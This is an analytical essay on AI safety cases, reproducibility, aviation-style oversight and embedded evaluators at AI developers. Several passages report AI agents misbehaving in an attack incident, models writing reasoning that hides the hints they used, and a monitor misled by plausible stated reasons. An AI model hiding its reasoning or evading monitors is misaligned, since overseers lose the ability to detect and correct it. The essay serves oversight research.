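You can test how much of the work a document captures by asking someone who wasn't involved to repeat the work from it. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), the machine-learning researcher Edward Raff reports his attempts to reproduce the main claims of 255 papers without using the original code. He succeeded with 162, or 63.5%.

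Raff had asked the authors for help with 50 of the papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied, and only one of the 24 whose authors did not. Authors who answer questions may also write better papers, but that alone is hard to accept as the explanation for a drop from 85% to 4%. The missing knowledge was mostly what Collins calls relational, because the authors could supply it by email once somebody asked.

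He also looked for features of the papers that correlated with successful reproduction. Readable papers that stated all their settings were easier to reproduce, while papers with many equations per page were harder. Releasing the code made no significant difference. The results come from one man's attempts to reproduce papers that interested him, so another reader would not get exactly the same rates.

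OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) set AI agents a similar task, to reproduce 20 recent machine-learning papers from scratch. Its makers scored the attempts against 8,316 separate requirements. They could not write these from the papers alone, so they worked with an author of each paper, usually for weeks, to settle what a successful replication would include. They also gave the agents a sheet of clarifications. The best agent scored 21%. On three of the papers, a group of machine-learning PhD students and graduates scored 41% after 48 hours of work. Newer agents would probably do much better, but they too would be working from papers whose gaps the authors had already helped to fill.

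*SciReplicate-Bench* (2025), by Yanzheng Xiang and colleagues, asked models to write code for 100 algorithms described in 36 papers. The best model produced working code for 39% of the algorithms. Missing or inconsistent descriptions in the papers were among the main obstacles, and a more capable model could overcome these problems only by guessing correctly.

A developer could use the same test on its own safety cases. It could give the Model M documents to an engineer from another team, ask her to rerun the network test, and write down every question she has to ask. Each question that a colleague can answer in a sentence points to an omission, which the developer can fix by adding the answer to the document. If she follows every answer and still gets a different result, the team may be relying on something it can't state. This would take a few weeks for a test like Model M's, but a full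 training run would cost too much to repeat.

### When more records make matters worse

Readers can miss important changes in long documents, even when they have good reason to look for them. Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen studied two decades of American companies' annual and quarterly reports for *Lazy Prices* (2020). Most companies largely repeat last year's text. Those that made substantial changes tended to do worse afterwards, but their share prices barely moved when the reports came out and fell over the following months. Investors had apparently missed the changes, although anyone could have found them by comparing two public documents. Readers of a safety case that grows by fifty pages with each model would face the same difficulty.

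People also write records differently when they expect new readers. In a 2012 study, Tom Delbanco and colleagues let patients at three American medical centres read their doctors' notes. Between 3% and 36% of the doctors, depending on the site, said they had changed what they wrote. Some changes may have been improvements, such as clearer language, but a doctor who softens a remark about a patient's drinking makes the note less useful to the next doctor.

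The effect is probably stronger when the new reader is a court. Garfinkel's clinic protected itself by keeping records, but a company can also protect itself by keeping fewer. In his 2024 ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, Judge Amit Mehta remarked on how far the company had gone to avoid creating a paper trail. Google had trained staff to be careful about what they wrote, and by default it deleted internal chats after a day.

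OpenAI's guidelines depend on staff being willing to write down objections. The company has since dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals have made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and that it fired nobody for raising safety concerns. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. But an employee deciding how frankly to write a dissent will think about what could happen to her, and OpenAI's explanation may not reassure her if she doesn't know what it counts as mishandling.

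Legal protection can encourage people to report mistakes. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run scheme within ten days generally avoid a fine or suspension, and the scheme removes their names from the reports. AI companies could offer something similar for honest mistakes in training models, although only a legislature could keep the reports out of court.

Finally, there are far too many transcripts for people to read. OpenAI wants monitors with high recall, meaning that they catch nearly all misbehaviour of known kinds. Suppose agents make a million attempts at tasks per day and misbehave in 100 of them. A monitor that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise:

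95 + 1% × 999,900 ≈ 10,094 alerts.

That is about seven alerts a minute, and fewer than one in a hundred are genuine. Staff could not clear every alert within 30 minutes, so they would have to limit the rule to high-priority ones. The definition of high priority would determine which transcripts anyone reads, so it belongs in the safety case.

### AI summaries and an agent's stated reasons

Developers increasingly use AI models to read what people can't, but the models' summaries can leave out the conditions under which a statement is true. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 AI-written summaries of scientific texts with the originals for *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025). The AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain broad generalisations. The models tested are now old, but the same mistake would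 be serious in a safety case, where "The model failed 50 attempts at ten tasks on simulated networks" could easily become "the model cannot break into networks".

A developer can have a person compare a random sample of summaries with their transcripts. If the person checks 60 summaries and finds none that misleads, the 3/n approximation puts the rate of misleading summaries below about 5%. This is good enough for routine reporting, but not for finding a single important transcript among 10,000.

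Outsiders usually see even less. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, users normally see final answers, tool use and summaries of the reasoning. OpenAI withholds the full reasoning partly because other developers could use it to train models without the same safeguards. This concern is legitimate, but users who want to know why an agent did something have to rely on a summary of its stated reasons.

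The reasons a model writes down may not be its real ones. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava replied in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without the model naming it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. This is a fair objection to the percentages, but an investigator who needs to learn about the hint still would not find it in the text.

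Written reasons can even mislead a monitor. AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's actions in a simulation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. It may have accepted plausible excuses, but OpenAI's system card does not explain the result or give the number of records. Exame mentions other experiments in which reading the reasoning helped. A developer could run the monitor both ways and have a person review the cases where the results differ.

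OpenAI has become more pessimistic about monitoring models through their written reasoning. In March 2026, it published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, which presented this limited control as reassuring. By November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) had found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on other models' output can increase that control. They also found that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. They call their measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

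Investigators can return an AI agent to the moment before a decision, change one thing and run it again, which they can't do with people such as the staff who were on call on 27 June. Suppose an agent joins an attack in 60 of 100 reruns, but in only 10 of 100 after the investigators delete a message telling it that the task is impossible. The message evidently affected its decision, whether or not the agent mentioned it. OpenAI's guidelines recommend experiments of this general kind for finding the causes of misbehaviour.

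### Do the decision-makers understand the case?

These records are of little use if the person who approves a run doesn't understand them. A well-written safety case used to be decent evidence that somebody did, because writing one required understanding. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this no longer holds now that companies work under time pressure and AI can produce a coherent document that no person has thought through. They propose making understanding something an auditor can assess.

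The method has two parts. The first is a document called an Understanding Basis, which justifies the safety argument in four ways:

1. The argument is internally coherent.
2. It rests on evidence and fact.
3. Its simplifications are "true enough" for the decision.
4. It agrees with outside knowledge, or explains why it doesn't.

The third requirement comes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who calls useful simplifications "felicitous falsehoods". One such simplification in the Model M case is the assumption that all 50 attempts were independent, which is at best roughly true.

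The second part is a Personal Understanding Statement, in which the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make the decision. She has to show that she can do five things (explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise) for each of four subjects: the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and the company's framing of it. This makes 20 combinations. She also lists what she does not understand and says whether it matters.

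A reviewer could test the manager approving Model M by asking her to predict what would happen to the 5.8% bound if the scanner had failed in 20 attempts. She would probably have to guess if she had only read a summary, but if she understood the argument, she would know that the bound would rise and would ask whether the scanner had in fact failed.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios. One was an imaginary robotics company's decision about whether to let an AI agent write its product code. The other was the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found that they could apply the method and that it improved the design and the safety argument as they worked. However, they played the roles themselves, and Robin Bloomfield had helped create both the method and the style of safety case it builds on. They also devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding,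 but nobody has taken them, so it is unknown whether a busy executive would do so or whether those who passed would make better decisions.

The proposal mainly addresses omission, by bringing out assumptions, gaps and disagreements that people could have stated but had no reason to. It also helps with tacit knowledge to a limited extent, because a prediction test can show that someone has a skill even if she can't describe it. For example, an engineer can prove that she recognises faulty training curves by sorting a hundred of them. Unease also counts as a reason to look for flaws in the argument, so the GPT-4o testers' doubts would have had official standing.

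But these tests are for the person who makes the decision, and the engineers hold most of the tacit knowledge. An executive who passed every test would still have to trust the engineers' judgement, which the method allows if she can justify that trust. Her best justification would be a record of how often their judgement had been right, which most developers would have to start keeping.

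## Can outsiders inside a company learn what its documents omit?

Regulators are even less able than a company's executives to check engineers' judgement, because the engineers work for somebody else. American aviation has faced this problem for about a century. In *Watching the Watchmaker*, Downer (2009) argues that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot judge most of the technology in a new aircraft, so it judges the people who build it.

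### Judging the engineers

Even a simple-looking test requires judgements that few outsiders could make. Before testers fire dead birds from a cannon into an engine to see whether it can survive a collision, they have to agree which part of the engine is most vulnerable and choose a speed. The FAA uses 200 knots, while critics prefer 250, the fastest an airliner may fly below 10,000 feet. The FAA replies that a faster bird would put less stress on the critical part of the fan blade, but the pilots' association doubts this. Materials scientists, statisticians and ornithologists all have something to contribute to the choice of speed, which is only one setting in a test of a single component.

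The FAA therefore appoints some of the manufacturer's engineers to check the design on its behalf. The manufacturer pays these designees, who usually have 15 to 20 years' experience. The FAA had about three designees for each member of its certification staff in 1980, and eleven by 1992. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, concluded in 1993 that designees carried out 90% to 95% of the regulatory work.

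The FAA still has to decide which engineers to trust. Its staff talk to designers constantly, so they hear who is careful, which teams are struggling and whether respected engineers have doubts about a design. They need to understand the field to follow these conversations, but they don't need to be able to design the part themselves. Regulators can learn from this gossip about skills and worries that nobody has written down, although an author could hardly cite it in a safety case.

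One objection to designees is that they have a conflict of interest. Several official investigations dismissed this objection because crashes are bad for business. For example, a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s ruined the DC-10's reputation, and its manufacturer eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds this reasoning credible but incomplete, since a company whose future depends on a new aircraft is also under pressure to finish it. He still sees no practical alternative, because any regulator would depend on the manufacturer's knowledge.

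Regulators who work closely with an industry may also adopt its idea of safety. The FAA and the manufacturers define a safe aircraft as one that doesn't crash. Campaigners for smoke hoods and backward-facing seats, which could help passengers survive a crash, have therefore struggled to be heard.

### Why airliners are reliable

If the FAA can't check most of the technology, it is surprising that so few airliners crash. It requires the mean time between failures of a critical system to be at least a billion hours. To show this by testing a single system, engineers would have to run it for more than 114,000 years. They instead install two or more and multiply the probabilities. If each of two independent systems has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is:

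0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001, or one in 100 million.

But the systems may not be independent. Birds fly in flocks, for example, so a bird strike on one engine makes a strike on the other more likely.

Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that such calculations deserve little confidence, but prove accurate because of three practices. Manufacturers change their designs slowly; air forces used computerised flight controls for decades before manufacturers put them in airliners. Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft for many hours a day, which reveals rare faults. Investigators then find the causes, and engineers correct them. The FAA is in effect predicting that a new airliner will do about as well as the similar ones before it.

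Concorde broke with the standard design. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights, one of which ended in a fatal crash. Downer concludes that Concorde was about a tenth as reliable as ordinary airliners, or worse. One crash is weak evidence, since even an aircraft with a one in a million risk per flight would have about a 5% chance of crashing at least once in 50,000 flights. His argument is stronger when he says that Concorde flew too rarely for its long run without an accident to prove much.

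AI developers meet one of Downer's conditions fairly well. Millions of people use their models, so common faults appear quickly, as GPT-4o's flattery did. The design is much less stable. Developers replace their best models within months, and nobody specifies in advance everything a new one will be able to do. Nearly all of these models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, but the dangerous abilities come from training and grow from one version to the next. A weak model's good record is therefore poor evidence about a stronger model.

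Developers have also begun to learn from failures in public, although they usually investigate their own failures. OpenAI has its employees try new models before release, which is a little like having the air force use a new technology first, but the trial is far shorter. Without a long record of similar models, an AI regulator would have to rely even more than the FAA does on knowing whom to trust.

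### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, a new version of a 1960s aircraft, had larger engines that changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings led MCAS to push the noses of two aircraft down repeatedly until they crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres and let it move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights showed poor handling at low speed, engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. They also removed a condition that required a second kind of sensor to agree. An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that Boeing had not updated its certification documents to reflect the changes. The panel concluded that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS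 and could not assess it independently.

According to a 2020 report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. OpenAI had a similar problem in July 2026, when leaders responsible for incidents didn't know about a message board that one of the company's teams had noticed in May.

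The official reviews also show how far delegation had gone:

| Finding | Source |
|---|---|
| The FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 | Inspector general, 2020 |
| In a 2016 survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA and responded had perceived potential undue pressure | House transportation committee, 2020 |
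| In the same survey, 29% worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure | House transportation committee, 2020 |

Delegation on this scale was nothing new, so it can't be the whole explanation. The more damaging change may have been that the FAA no longer knew its designees as well. Under a system that Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose the designees and they reported to its managers. A little over 40 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of them. An official responsible for more than 30 people chosen by someone else is unlikely to learn much from them informally. Congress seems to have agreed, because in 2020 it gave the FAA back the power to approve designees individually.

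The case counts more heavily against Downer's second argument. Boeing presented MCAS as a small addition to an existing system, so the aircraft's resemblance to older 737s helped hide what was new. The industry also learned too slowly from the first crash. FAA staff estimated that MCAS could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody corrected it. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

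Anyone who knew about the 2016 change and had read the safety documents could have seen that the documents were out of date. This is a good reason to place outsiders in AI companies, but access alone is not enough, since some FAA staff knew about the change. Somebody must also have the job of comparing the engineers' work with the documents.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the non-profit that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, first did a similar review at Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic had written a pilot report on the risk that its models, chiefly Claude Opus 4, might act on aims of their own and sabotage work or otherwise cause a catastrophe. METR saw unredacted drafts and existing internal documents, got written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it disagreed with parts of the argument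 and thought some of the evidence was weaker than Anthropic did. METR tried to mark each place where private evidence had influenced its conclusions, so readers would know which parts they had to take on trust.

METR (2026) published its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, again after reading an unredacted version. It thought Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. Less than four weeks later, Anthropic disclosed the larger of the errors that had let graders see this model's reasoning. METR could hardly have found that error by reading the report, and would have needed to look at what the graders received.

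METR's May review of the risk report's section on automated research was much more critical. METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the models, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating it completely. Anyone who understood surveys could have made some of these criticisms from the report alone, without access to the company.

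### Evaluators with employee-level access

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let embedded evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would follow. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with access to a company's staff and systems comparable to an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

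OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The table compares the two arrangements.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Subject | The company's risks, incidents and practices | A separate set of questions for each organisation, mostly about models, tests and monitors |
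| Access to systems | Roughly the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Whatever OpenAI and the assessor agree the work requires, such as code, training data and monitoring systems |
| Access to people | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not on an approved list |

Anthropic keeps customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models off limits, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The company can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly criticise. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval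 to publish.

These terms had their first serious test in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where they have to trust METR, but they can't check its judgement. That matters more than usual because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

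OpenAI's programme has disappointed some safety researchers. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no set standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, thought the four organisations were good choices but the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. He is right, since an OpenAI employee can read Slack and talk to colleagues without an approved list.

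Slack matters because staff use it to discuss decisions as they make them. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack did not explain why staff let a test continue on 27 June, but the Slack messages from that day might. Although the four outside assessors will do useful work, none has the job of finding out how staff make decisions, which makes it less likely that anyone will look at those messages. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests.

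### Who pays the evaluators

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting company. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to lead the work, and Anthropic is paying for it. The two companies were already business partners. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

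Anthropic has since written that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture may well pass this test, because its revenue is roughly $70 billion a year and it could survive without Anthropic. But the managers who sell Claude to Accenture's clients would still dislike a report that frightened those clients, so the letter's standard is better than a test of financial dependence.

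The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid those auditors from a central fund, and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories polluted less. The researchers made several changes at once, so the change in payment may account for only part of the improvement. An auditor's opinion of a safety case would also be much harder to recheck than a pollution reading.

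METR's *Featured Research* notes that METR takes no payment for its reviews, although companies have given it access to models and free use of them. But METR can't do this work unless the companies let it in, and after the Hugging Face investigation it admitted that concern about future invitations had influenced what it wrote. A law giving evaluators a right of entry would remove much of this pressure.

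### Who will talk to them

Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. In early October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang while it was still negotiating with its assessors. The three then published the open letter about staff being afraid to speak. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in the Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

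OpenAI maintains that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information and that their safety concerns had nothing to do with the dismissals. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company also alleged a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' letter. OpenAI gave no details and said it generally keeps employment matters private. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers' letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

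Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can raise real concerns and also share a file he shouldn't have. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR six weeks later.

Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, the effect on other staff could be large. Suppose four employees know about a problem and each independently has a 50% chance of telling the evaluators. The chance that the evaluators hear about it is:

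1 − 0.5^4 ≈ 94%.

If the four employees become more cautious and each has only a 10% chance of speaking, the chance that at least one speaks falls to 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. If the evaluators can speak only to people on a list that excludes all four, they will have to find the problem some other way. OpenAI could reduce the harm by telling staff in writing exactly what they may discuss with evaluators, and by promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules.

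### What the law could open

All of these arrangements are voluntary, including the White House accord under which companies promised independent assessments. Legislators in California and Illinois have drafted bills with stronger powers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire an auditor every year and give the auditor unredacted material. The auditor would have assessed the company's internal controls as well as its compliance.

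A 2025 draft of California's AI law, SB 53, would have required yearly audits of developers from 2030. Auditors would have seen everything a developer produced to comply with the law, and any other material they reasonably needed. They would also have reported any part of the developer's safety protocol too unclear for them to judge whether the developer had followed it. Such a report would have been useful in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI and its critics read the same sentence differently. The legislature removed the audits before passing the bill. A 2025 Illinois bill, HB 3506, also proposed yearly audits by an outside firm.

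Audits of this kind would mainly catch misstatements and broken promises. An auditor can quickly find out whether a company reviewed every training run. It is harder to tell whether the reviewers understood what they were reading, or whether the protocol missed the main danger. The FAA had extensive rules and the power to enforce them, but it still didn't understand MCAS.

A lawsuit can give outsiders more access. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand internal messages and question staff under oath, which no embedded evaluator can do. But they will be looking for evidence of wrongdoing, so they may not ask much about ordinary work.

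### What an ethnographer could add

An ethnographer spends months or years among people as they work, trying to learn what they take for granted. Auditors, by contrast, usually arrive with a list of requirements, and METR with questions about risk. No sociologist or anthropologist appears to have published an ethnography of a frontier AI developer, but one did study an earlier generation of AI researchers.

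Diana Forsythe, an American anthropologist, began fieldwork in 1986 in laboratories that built expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's reasoning. When she asked the researchers about their work, they talked about solving problems and writing programs. She also saw them hold meetings, answer messages and keep the laboratory running, which they tended not to count as real work. Similarly, they built their programs mainly from interviews with specialists and seldom watched them at work. The laboratories were small and their technology has largely disappeared, but her finding is still a warning to anyone who relies on interviews, because even candid engineers may leave out tasks they don't think of as work.

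At an AI developer, an ethnographer could sit with the person on call for a few weeks. She might notice that staff close a certain alert without reading it, or that everyone checks with one particular engineer before they trust a test. Staff wouldn't think to mention these habits, even though they weren't hiding them. She could then give the evaluators a list of things to measure, such as how often staff close that alert within a minute.

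A company might hesitate to admit ethnographers because a two-year study would describe models it had long since replaced, and because ethnographers see trade secrets and private conversations. They may therefore have to let the company read their drafts. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators should have privacy too, because it is hard to trust evaluators who can't keep their own work private. METR's staff at Anthropic, for example, use company laptops, so the company could in principle see which questions they were pursuing. An ethnographer's field notes would need even more protection, since they could identify an employee who had criticised a manager.

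Observers may also come to think like their hosts. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has compared its arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks. But when the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis, his 2009 report described a culture in which they were too deferential to the banks. One person told him they had seen this set in within three weeks of starting the job.

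Some of this closeness is unavoidable, because an outsider has to learn the engineers' language to understand their conversations. Harry Collins, who studied the laser builders, spent more than 30 years among physicists who search for gravitational waves. In 2006 he answered a set of technical questions about their field, and physicists who compared his answers with a real expert's could not reliably tell which were his. By then he could follow almost any conversation in the field, but its habits would no longer have seemed strange to him.

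Developers and evaluators could get some of the benefits of both experienced and new assessors by replacing part of the team every few months. The experienced members would understand the technical arguments, and the newcomers would still ask why nobody reads a particular alert. OpenAI's rules on conflicts of interest include cooling-off periods, which may discourage assessors from seeking a job with their host. These periods will do less to protect the independence of an assessor who doesn't want to join the company but has started to agree with it.
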